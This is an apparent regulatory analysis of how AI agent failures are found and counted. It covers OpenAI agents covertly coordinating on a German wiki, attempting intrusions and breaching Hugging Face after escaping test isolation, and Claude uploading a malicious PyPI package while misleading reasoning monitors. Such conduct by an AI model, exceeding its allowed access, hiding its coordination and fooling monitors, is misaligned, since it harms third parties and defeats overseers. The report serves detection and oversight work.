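A wiki that normally gets two edits a year received 13,000 in a week, so the activity was plainly automated. Linking it to one company took several kinds of evidence.

Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The references to OpenAI are weak evidence that its agents created the accounts, because anyone can choose such a name. The dates in the names are stronger evidence, because a prankster would have been unlikely to invent them. The researchers think that OpenAI told each agent it was running on a different, randomly chosen date, and that the agents used those dates to tell themselves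 apart.

The network addresses were more informative. A website can record the internet address behind each edit, and public registries list the organisation that holds each block of addresses. Of the roughly 17,000 edits, 98.5 per cent came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. Many other companies also rent computers there, so this is consistent with OpenAI being the source but doesn't rule out others.

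Within several minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI lists as belonging to ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. The wiki received 380,901 requests from those addresses in June. An outsider would find this pattern hard to fake, so it is strong evidence that the agents ran on OpenAI's models. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was running the agents, since a customer's agents might have used the same models.

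The researchers argued that an OpenAI customer was unlikely to have run the agents. Running so many agents for six weeks would have been expensive for an outsider, the researchers could not find the task among public tests, and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. Each of these arguments is reasonable but inconclusive.

From 21 June, 13 new IP addresses visited the wiki and moved between pages the way a person does. A public registry lists their address blocks under "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", so somebody on OpenAI's network almost certainly opened those pages. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because they behaved similarly, but this attribution is less certain. The agents stopped on 22 June, after editing on 26 of the previous 30 days, and the researchers infer that OpenAI had intervened. The timing supports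 this inference, but the task could also have ended that day by coincidence, and a few agents came back in July.

As Ars Technica points out, the attribution was an educated guess until OpenAI confirmed it, though by then a very good one.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first said it could not "meaningfully respond" to a report it had not reviewed, and it disputed that the activity was hacking, according to The Next Web. It later confirmed on X that the agents were its own. According to the dpa-AFX article *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, the company did not comment on details such as agents impersonating one of the wiki's administrators.

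Nolan reports that OpenAI compared the case to others it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for such disclosures. Sources inside the company told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Mowshowitz, a sharp critic of OpenAI's conduct here, dates its reply to 31 August, four days before the researchers published. If the address evidence is right, somebody at OpenAI had seen the pages ten weeks before that reply.

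### The sites that volunteers found next

The researchers published their data with their report, and within hours other people were using it to search for more traces. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on Discord, had soon collected at least 14 sites. Most held only a few posts, much of the material had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers had not traced most of the sites to a company.

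On 9 September, Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* compared the work of six investigators or groups. Everyone Reuters spoke to put the number of new sites above ten. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The searchers were mostly looking for the same agents, so their counts overlap, and adding them together would count some sites more than once. Von Arx said of the total, "We have no idea how much is out there."

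The agents were findable because they had copied very specific material from place to place. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, matched codes, document numbers and links from DseWiki's edits to other sites. Inc. Russia gives several of the matches:

- On a Massachusetts teacher's chemistry wiki, agents had written the same web address of the US Securities and Exchange Commission ten times in different forms. It turned up again in the public click statistics of a University of Toronto link shortener.
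- A Polish text forum and a video game wiki both had links to the same two US budget documents, with identical file and folder numbers.
- The Polish forum also had almost 120 messages about cancer statistics for Iowa, most of them from 16 June, the day the agents started to coordinate on DseWiki.

A match is stronger when the matching text is rarer. Two strangers might easily both ask about cancer in Iowa, but they are unlikely to post the same long file number on two obscure sites in the same weeks. A matching date also strengthens the link, and the Polish forum has both a rare subject and a matching date.

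DeGraff also found an access key for an FBI database of crime statistics in a public log at Vanderbilt University. He told the FBI and the university about the key and did not test it. The database holds public figures, and the researchers quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) stress that the agents had not hacked a private database.

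### Logs that show requests as well as posts

An agent that only fetches information leaves nothing on a wiki page, but it may appear in other records. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the records of urlquery.net, a security service that visits web addresses on request and keeps a report of each scan. They released data on tens of thousands of queries that apparently came from AI agents.

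The evidence of agent activity is fairly strong from 6 March 2026. In the first case, an agent was trying to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics and tried more elaborate methods each time it failed. The team is less sure that the same agents made the cruder bursts of requests for Thai government data and theme park figures from November 2025.

In May and June, agents also tried to break into three providers of public data, though their tasks had nothing to do with hacking: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute, but not the one on New Mexico, to the DseWiki agents through shared targets, methods and timing. The wider urlquery traffic collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity, which suggests one decision or event inside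 OpenAI ended both.

None of the three attempts appears to have succeeded, although the public records are incomplete. On the day the study appeared, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. Cable and colleagues think the two cases probably overlap. If they do, the public log includes these attempts but may not include the ones that succeeded.

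The owner of a website can see far more than the public can. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems and published the results on 5 October. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), almost all the edits the foundation attributes to OpenAI's agents were tests in areas that ordinary readers never see, and a few tried to misuse a citation tool. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikimedia data service in May. Members of the public could have found the edits, but not most of the requests.

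Wikimedia found no evidence that agents had used its sites to coordinate or had compromised its systems. It published a list of the edits, so outsiders can at least check those (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). OpenAI told Khaleej Times that it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity (*Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits*, 2026). It is unclear from these accounts whether the agents were being tested or working for customers.

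### A procedure for searching public logs

A regulator's analyst could copy much of this work with ordinary tools:

1. Choose sites that keep open, dated logs, such as old wikis, text-sharing sites, link shorteners with public statistics, and scanning services. Quiet sites are best. A burst of 13,000 edits is unmistakable on DseWiki and would be easy to overlook on Wikipedia.
2. Save a copy before doing anything else, because owners clean up. The researchers host their own copy of the wiki pages, with personal information removed as far as they could manage.
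3. Look for sudden bursts, families of similar names, and posts that repeat the same task or question.
4. Take the rarest strings (long file numbers, invented names) and search for them on other sites, noting the dates.
5. Check the network origin of the edits against public registries and against the address lists that developers publish for their tools.
6. Ask the site's owner for server logs, which show visits as well as edits, and ask whether a customer or a researcher had permission to run a bot.
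7. Ask the developer whether the agents are its own, what task they had, and when its staff found out.

The last step depends on some power to compel an answer. Volunteers have none. The EU's AI Office does, through its requests for information.

An analyst's visits also leave traces. DseWiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses, which is how the researchers spotted OpenAI's staff.

### Where the method fails

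Searches of public websites can't find traces that agents leave in a company's private systems, such as internal documents, chat channels and email. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, coordinated on a message board inside OpenAI's systems.

DseWiki was an easy case in hindsight, because thousands of agents had the same task and many of them signed with OpenAI's name. A customer's agent that posts once under its user's account would look like any other user. Searching public websites for traces is therefore much better at finding mass tests that have spilled onto the web than failures in deployment. Network addresses do not always help, since some of the DseWiki agents' edits came through other cloud companies or an anonymising network. Wikimedia complained about the effort attribution took even with its own logs, and wants agents to operate in a way that website owners can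 easily identify.

Since 4 September, anyone has been able to read how these agents wrote and imitate them convincingly. A post reliably dated before then is much better evidence, because few outsiders knew what to imitate. The traces on urlquery run to 16 September, so the most recent ones could be imitations.

Sites sometimes delete the traces agents leave, and publicity can lead them to restrict editing, which prevents new ones. In early September, DseWiki began requiring a password to edit, according to *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* on the German site ifun.de, so new agents are unlikely to write there. Copies of deleted material sometimes survive. A LessWrong post, *public evidence of the openai huggingface ai attack*, describes using OpenAI's coding agent to find a copy of code from the Hugging Face attack after the companies had tried to remove the evidence.

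Finding these traces has depended on volunteers. Nobody had a duty to check DseWiki's log, and the report came 103 days after the agents' first edit there. Later searches were quick because the first team had published its data, but searching for DseWiki's names and file numbers mostly finds more of the same agents. It would miss another developer's agents that had different habits and a different task.

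### Decoy servers

Researchers can build a decoy server, or honeypot, instead of waiting for agents to visit a suitable site. A honeypot looks like a real target but has no legitimate users, so every visitor is worth examining. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* is designed for AI agents that try to break into computers. Its public figures list attempts by address and country, with 156,368 from the busiest address. The figures don't separate attempts by AI agents from those by the ordinary scripts that constantly probe the internet, so a regulator cannot yet use them to estimate how common such agents are.

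This kind of decoy would probably also have missed the DseWiki agents, which were looking up statistics and needed somewhere to leave notes. A little-used old wiki with an open log, which is roughly what DseWiki was, would be a better trap for them. It would be cheap to run and produce few false alarms, but it would catch only agents that happened to choose it over other old wikis.

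## Estimating what the sources miss and whether failures are rising

The counts in the earlier sections include only cases that somebody noticed and made public, so none of them measures how often AI agents fail. A regulator who wants to know how many failures there were, or whether there were more than the year before, has to estimate how many cases the sources missed.

### Three unknowns behind every count

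The number of genuine reports in any source depends on three quantities:

reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the amount of agent use in which a failure could have occurred, such as the number of tasks people gave to agents in a month. The failure rate is the share of those tasks that went wrong. The reporting rate is the share of failures that were reported to the source. In each of the three invented months below, the source receives 100 reports.

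| | Tasks | Failure rate | Failures | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month A | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Month B | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Month C | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |

Each task in month B is ten times as likely to fail as in month A, which would be a reason to investigate the agents. Month C has a tenth as many failures as month A, but people report them more often. A regulator who sees only the 100 reports cannot tell which month they came from.

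Differences in reporting can badly distort comparisons between companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is probably higher because it published more about its models' misbehaviour. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

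Aviation has the same problem after decades of incident reporting. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says its voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how often events happen or to establish a stable trend. They apply the same caution to their own registry, because its yearly totals change with the mix of attacks, research findings and accidents that people choose to disclose.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

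Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, release them, and check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for two lists of incidents. If the lists contain n1 and n2 incidents and share m of them, the total number N is roughly:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose a consumer complaints office lists 200 agent failures, a newspaper lists 50, and ten failures are on both lists. The office caught ten of the newspaper's 50 cases, or one in five. If the newspaper's cases are a fair sample of all failures, the office caught about one in five overall, so the total is about 200 × 50 / 10 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 240 different failures, which leaves about 760 that neither found.

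Because only ten cases overlap, the estimate is very imprecise, with a standard 95 per cent range of roughly 500 to 1,400.

The method also assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Copying breaks this assumption. If the newspaper's reporters read the office's list and write up 30 more of its cases, the newspaper's list grows to 80 and the overlap to 40. The estimate falls to 200 × 80 / 40 = 400, although the true number of failures has not changed, and the office's list looks more complete than it is.

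Dramatic failures also make the estimate too low, even without any copying, because they attract the attention of both sources. Specialisation makes it too high. If the office hears mainly from consumers and the newspaper writes mainly about software companies, the lists might share only two cases, and the estimate would rise to 5,000. The estimate is also too high if an analyst fails to recognise two entries as the same event.

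Sources on AI incidents often draw on one another. All 1,600 records in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker come from the AI Incident Database, which has about 1,700. The formula would give 1,700 × 1,600 / 1,600 = 1,700, as if the database had missed nothing. The OECD's monitor also has entries about the Observatory's own reports. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for instance, records the whole collection of 698 incidents as one event.

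The Observatory and the AI Incident Database would make a better pair, since the Observatory searches X and the database relies mostly on news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured "only a small fraction" of their incidents, but they did not publish the number of shared cases, so nobody can calculate an estimate from the overlap. The totals do differ widely. The database added 148 records of all kinds between May and July 2026, according to Atherton, and many of them had nothing to do with agents. The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July alone.

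Even an exact count of the overlap would be hard to interpret, because the database requires harm or near harm, while the Observatory also counts minor disobedience. A small overlap would therefore reflect cases the database's editors leave out on purpose as well as cases they miss. For a usable estimate, an analyst would have to choose a category that both sources cover, such as deployed agents that destroyed a user's data, and match the cases by hand. The analyst would also have to drop any case that reached both sources from the same post or article, as Summer Yue's did.

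### How much drug regulators miss

Drug safety has much better figures on under-reporting. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the number of reactions reported with the number found or predicted by a more thorough method, such as reviewing patients' records. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

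If the Observatory missed 94 per cent of agent failures, the median rate for drugs, its 306 incidents for July would represent about 5,100 failures. At 82 per cent they would represent 1,700, and at 98 per cent 15,300. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the reporting rate for agent failures. It could be lower than for drugs, since doctors have training and an official form and most users of agents have neither. It could also be higher among software developers on X, who can post a screenshot in seconds and may gain an audience.

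The review's findings on severity are more useful to a regulator, because they show that serious problems often go unreported too. In the general practice studies that made the comparison, the median under-reporting rate was 80 per cent for serious reactions and 95 per cent for all reactions. In hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95 per cent. A regulator should therefore not assume that a serious agent failure will become public by itself.

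### Anthropic's search of its past tests

One way to measure a reporting rate is to search a defined set of cases thoroughly and check how many of the failures had already been reported. Anthropic did roughly this in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have been able to reach the internet. In six runs, the models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left internet access open although the models had been told they had none.

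Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. It is rare to know both the number of failures and the total number of runs, as we do here. Apparently nobody had reported any of the failures before the search. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The most serious case involved a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

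In another case, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for most Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically detected the package and removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. But nothing in the published account suggests that anyone at PyPI knew an AI agent was responsible until Anthropic told them.

The review found three of the four incidents now known. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while preparing material for METR and found the fourth incident, which dated from January.

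Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That result makes it much less likely that Anthropic's tests contain another intrusion as serious, but it does not rule out milder failures. A model that reviews transcripts can also be misled. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI case, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them too. The search is a poor guide to how often customers' agents fail, because customers use them for different work and with safeguards that these tests lacked.

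A testing team can record exposure from the start. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. That is nearly 2,000 times the share in Anthropic's search, but the British team counted any action outside the test's limits, while Anthropic was looking for break-ins at real organisations. The 10 runs contained 19 separate out-of-scope actions, most of them from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only if the publisher defines both a failure and a unit of exposure.

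### Who is least visible

Some groups are much less likely than others to notice an agent's failure, recognise it and make it public.

Employees of firms that treat agent failures as confidential are one such group. Their agents may have access to customer records and live systems, but the employees may not be free to share a transcript. Companies hold back details even when they disclose a failure. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI case but withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. METR's list includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, so some firms will report incidents to an intermediary they trust to protect their identity.

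Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so the model's developer never receives the conversations. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue that reporting should cover everyone in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the company that deploys the agent. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that locally run models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the victims would have evidence of an attack, but the model's developer would have no logs of it.

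Matias and Zhang also argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive not to report. They want to reduce the burden of reporting and set strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest.

Failures outside the English-speaking internet are also harder to find. The Observatory searches mostly in English, and X is blocked in mainland China. The AI Incident Database's roundup for February to April 2026 explains that local reporting matters for scams because they often imitate a person or institution that people in one place trust. An agent that books, buys or files forms through local services can fail in ways that a foreign editor would not find or understand.

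Failures are hardest to see when no single agent does anything obviously wrong, as in the example of the two filling stations. Reid and colleagues expect such failures at the scale of whole populations when agents meet on the open internet, where no authority governs them all.

In a hypothetical example, 5,000 people ask their assistants to find a table for Saturday night. Each assistant books three restaurants to be safe and cancels two of them an hour before dinner. The users are satisfied, so they have no reason to post about it. The restaurants lose money, but each sees only its own cancellations. The company that runs the booking platform could see the pattern, so a regulator trying to detect this kind of harm would have to ask platforms for data instead of waiting for complaints.

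These blind spots affect trends as well as totals, because the Observatory's reports come mainly from software developers. Meta released Muse, a system for agents, in September, and Matias and Zhang note that it quickly reached more than four million users. If growth shifts from programmers to consumers who seldom recognise or post a failure, the average reporting rate will fall, and the Observatory's count could stay flat while failures rise.

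### Could the 4.9-fold rise be chance?

The Observatory's best-known trend is a 4.9-fold increase in the incidents it counted over its first five months, from 65 between 12 October and 12 November 2025 to 319 between 9 February and 12 March 2026. Both periods lasted 32 days.

A rough calculation shows that the increase was not luck. If the underlying rate had been the same in both periods, the 384 incidents would have split about evenly, with 192 in each, give or take about 10 by chance (half the square root of 384). The second period had 127 more than its expected share, which is 13 times the typical variation. Incidents tend to come in bursts, which makes chance variation somewhat larger, but after allowing for the clustering in the data, the excess is still nearly 10 times the typical variation.

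Shaffer Shane and colleagues ran statistical tests on the daily counts and reached the same conclusion. If the daily rate had not changed, the chance of a difference this large would be about 5 in a trillion by one test and lower by another.

False positives are also unlikely to explain the rise. Suppose the scoring model wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in every 1,000 (an invented rate). With 31,159 screened posts in the first period and 53,449 in the last, about 31 of the first period's incidents and 53 of the last period's would be false. Genuine incidents would then have risen from 34 to 266, nearly eightfold. A constant error rate would therefore make the rise look smaller than it was, and false positives could have created it only if the error rate increased over the five months.

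The team's data collection may have accounted for part of the rise. If it gathered the October posts months later, it would have missed any that users had since deleted. Its search terms include the names of products that did not exist in October, such as OpenClaw, so they fit the language of early 2026 at least as well as that of the previous autumn. Neither effect is likely large enough to produce a fivefold rise.

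### Four explanations for the rise

Reports did increase, but the increase could have come from more agent use, more capable agents, more attention or a higher failure rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they cannot separate these causes with their data.

**Attention** is the only one they could partly measure. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, while incidents rose 4.9-fold. The share of screened posts that became incidents therefore rose about 2.9-fold, from about 0.2 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

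The team also fitted a growth curve to all 152 days and found that incidents grew by about 47 per cent a month. Adjusting for the daily number of screened and negative posts cut the estimated growth rate from 0.013 to 0.008 a day, or roughly 27 per cent a month. The volume of discussion therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the trend on this measure. The remaining growth was still unlikely to be chance, although the evidence was much weaker in a version of the test that allowed for bursts (p = 0.006, or a 6 in 1,000 chance of seeing so strong a trend if there were none).

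This correction could remove too much or too little. Posts about misbehaving AI also increase when AI misbehaves more, so dividing by them may remove some of the real rise. But the total number of posts doesn't reflect changes in what people post. A user who had seen Summer Yue's screenshots might be more likely to screenshot their own agent's misconduct, which would give the post the evidence needed to score 5. Yue's case and the matplotlib case both happened in the final month. The pipeline merged the many posts about each one, but it could not remove posts about other people's cases that the publicity had prompted.

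Later counts are another reason to think public attention may affect how many incidents are reported. The daily average halved between March and June, and it is unlikely that agent use also fell by half. The average recovered in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins and agents were constantly in the news. Better models could also explain the drop in June, but not why the count nearly doubled a month later.

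More agent use is probably the largest cause of the original rise. If nothing else had changed, use would have had to grow almost fivefold in four months. That would be surprising for an established product but not for a new kind of tool. OpenClaw, for example, did not exist in October but was one of the most discussed agents by February. The Observatory could test this explanation by counting only incidents involving products available throughout the period, such as Replit's agent. If those rose much less than 4.9-fold, new products would account for much of the increase.

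**More capable agents** affect estimates of whether failures are rising because people trust them with more. Between November and March, the major developers released a series of new models designed for agent work, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Reid and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks agents can complete has grown rapidly. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so the failure rate per task can rise even if the agent is as reliable at each step as before. For example, if an agent makes a harmful mistake once in every 10,000 steps and the typical task grows from 20 steps to 100, the share of tasks that go wrong rises from about one in 500 to about one in 100, although the error rate per step has not changed.

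**A higher failure rate**, meaning that agents became more likely to misbehave in the same situation, would worry a regulator most. The Observatory's data do not show one. The best evidence comes from running different models through the same test, which keeps exposure constant and does not depend on the reporting rate. In Anthropic's simulated version of a misconfigured cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

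On that evidence, the failure rate for one kind of misconduct fell between models from the same company. Anthropic ran the test itself and is cautious about whether the results apply outside a simulation. The models are newer than those in the Observatory's first five months, so the test cannot explain the 4.9-fold rise. A similar test could settle whether failure rates are rising if outside testers ran each new model through the same set of ordinary tasks and published the results.

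The rise is therefore most likely due to many more people giving agents more to do, with extra attention adding to the count. This should not reassure a regulator much, because if agents fail as often per task as before but people give them five times as many tasks, five times as many people lose files.

### Turning counts into rates

Nearly all of these comparisons lack a measure of exposure, and public figures on agent use are too crude to supply one. Matias and Zhang report that developers and users had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were for unconstrained environments. But one download may lead to no tasks or to thousands, and user numbers, like those for Muse, have the same problem. The developers of hosted models have much better data, because every step an agent takes passes through their servers, but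 there is no public series of that data for the months the Observatory covers.

Crash reports for driverless cars show why it helps a regulator to know both the number of crashes and the distance driven. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes since 2021. Its first summary, published in June 2022, listed 130 crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems. Waymo accounted for 62 of them, more than any other company. NHTSA warned that the figures did not account for how far each company's cars had driven, so Waymo's higher count did not show that its cars were more dangerous.

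Waymo later published its mileage. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* that its cars had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles without a human driver, or about 15 in total. That was less than half the rate for human drivers in the same areas, which was just under five per million miles. The researchers worked for Waymo, but others could check their method because the crash reports and mileage were both public.

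Exposure data did not correct for under-reporting. NHTSA estimates that about 60 per cent of crashes that damage only property, and about a third of those that cause injuries, are never reported to the police. A company that has to report every minor crash would look worse than human drivers who settle minor damage privately. The Waymo study therefore compared police-reported crashes for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

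Miles are not all alike, and neither are an agent's steps. Reading a web page is much less risky than deleting a file, so the best equivalent of a mile is probably an action that changes something, such as a deletion, a payment or a sent message. Suppose a developer disclosed that its coding agent had run 400 million delete commands in February and 800 million in June, while confirmed reports of unwanted deletions rose from 40 to 60. The count would have gone up by half, but the rate would have fallen from 10 to 7.5 per 100 million commands, provided that users reported failures equally often in both months. (These numbers are also invented.)

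### Finding an unusual product without exposure data

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine either, so they look for a product whose reports contain an unusually large share of one kind of problem. The table applies this method to agents, using invented numbers.

| | Reports of unwanted deletion | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other agents | 90 | 810 | 900 |

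Deletions make up 30 per cent of the reports about Agent X and 10 per cent of the reports about other agents. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposes treating such a result as a signal worth investigating if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared value (a measure of how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce) is at least 4. Agent X meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared value above 30.

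The method works without exposure data because exposure affects both columns equally. If Agent X had twice as many users, it would have about 60 reports of deletion and 140 others, and the share would still be 30 per cent. The share would also stay the same if its users were twice as likely to report every kind of problem. This makes the ratio more robust than a raw count, which would double in both cases.

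The Observatory already has most of the data it would need to build tables like this one. To remove duplicates, Shaffer Shane and colleagues labelled posts with any of 20 product and company names and about 18 kinds of action, such as deleting data or impersonating someone. They could build a table for each combination of name and action every month, although many would contain too few cases to use.

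An analyst should compare a coding agent with other coding agents, because it works with files all day and will almost always have a larger share of deletion reports than a shopping agent. Publicity can also produce a false signal. After the news that Google's Antigravity had erased a user's drive, other Antigravity users may have been more likely to post about deletions in particular, which would raise the ratio even if the product had not changed.

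The ratio also misses a product that is worse in every respect. If Agent Y had every kind of failure twice as often as its competitors, all its report counts would double and its ratio would be 1. For the same reason, the method cannot show whether agents in general are failing more often. A high ratio is a reason to ask the developer about that kind of failure, and the answer should include how often the agent performs the action involved.

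## Checking a warning and acting on it in time

A high reporting ratio, a screenshot or a burst of edits on a quiet wiki gives a regulator a reason to look closer. Before the regulator warns the public or asks a company to stop work, it has to find out what happened, and several parties hold the evidence.

### Five checks

1. Is the evidence authentic? The regulator needs the original record, such as a server log, a shared conversation or a live page. Whoever posted the evidence, or the owner of the affected site, can usually supply it. A database entry is no substitute, as the OECD monitor's wrong dates for the DseWiki takeover show.
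2. Which agent was it, and whose? The owner of the affected site can see the network addresses and accounts the agent used, and the developer can see what its agents did. An investigator normally has to match the two records.
3. Did the operator instruct the act, did an attacker induce it, or did the agent do it on its own? An investigator needs everything the model received before it acted, including web pages and messages from other agents. The developer or the company running the agent has that text, and the user may have part of it.
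4. How severe was it? The victim is best placed to find out what the agent read, copied or changed, but may not know what else the agent reached.
5. Can it happen again? Somebody has to rerun the model under similar conditions and count the runs with and without the failure. That requires access to the model, which the developer usually controls.

Without the developer's help, a regulator can check whether a warning is authentic and sometimes identify the company involved, but it can rarely establish what caused the incident or how likely it is to happen again.

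### The Hugging Face breach by its dates

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

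The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The attack's start date comes from Fortune (2026), which relied on dates Hugging Face had published.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests after repairing an internal system that agents had compromised |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems |
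| 9 July | The attack begins, by Hugging Face's dating |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online and shares them on the board |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production servers |
| 13 July | The attack ends, and Hugging Face shuts the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
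| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links that activity to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish separate reports |

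The start date depends on what counts as the attack. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's servers to 11–13 July, while Fortune puts the start of the attack two days earlier. Once inside, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, on a weekend. No regulator could have received a report, checked it and responded in that time, so any useful outside warning would have had to come from an earlier event.

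Hugging Face quickly established that the attack was real and that an automated agent system was responsible, but not whose system it was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and still did not know which model was behind them. It first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A regulator that plans to examine such logs itself should have a model ready that it can run on its own computers.

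The two companies identified the agents by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. Matching the records took one day, but the companies could begin only after OpenAI had noticed something wrong in its own network.

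### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their investigation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is a useful model because they explained how they tested whether their evidence was complete and what they could not find out.

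The team originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, from 29 to 31 July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 and 15–16 August, for a total of six days. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

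OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would miss agents that had used the board without joining the attack. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for any use of the board during the incident. To see what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, but parts of many transcripts were missing, so they had a record of only a little over 90 per cent of it. A regulator with a second record to sample from could use the same test on any logs a company hands over.

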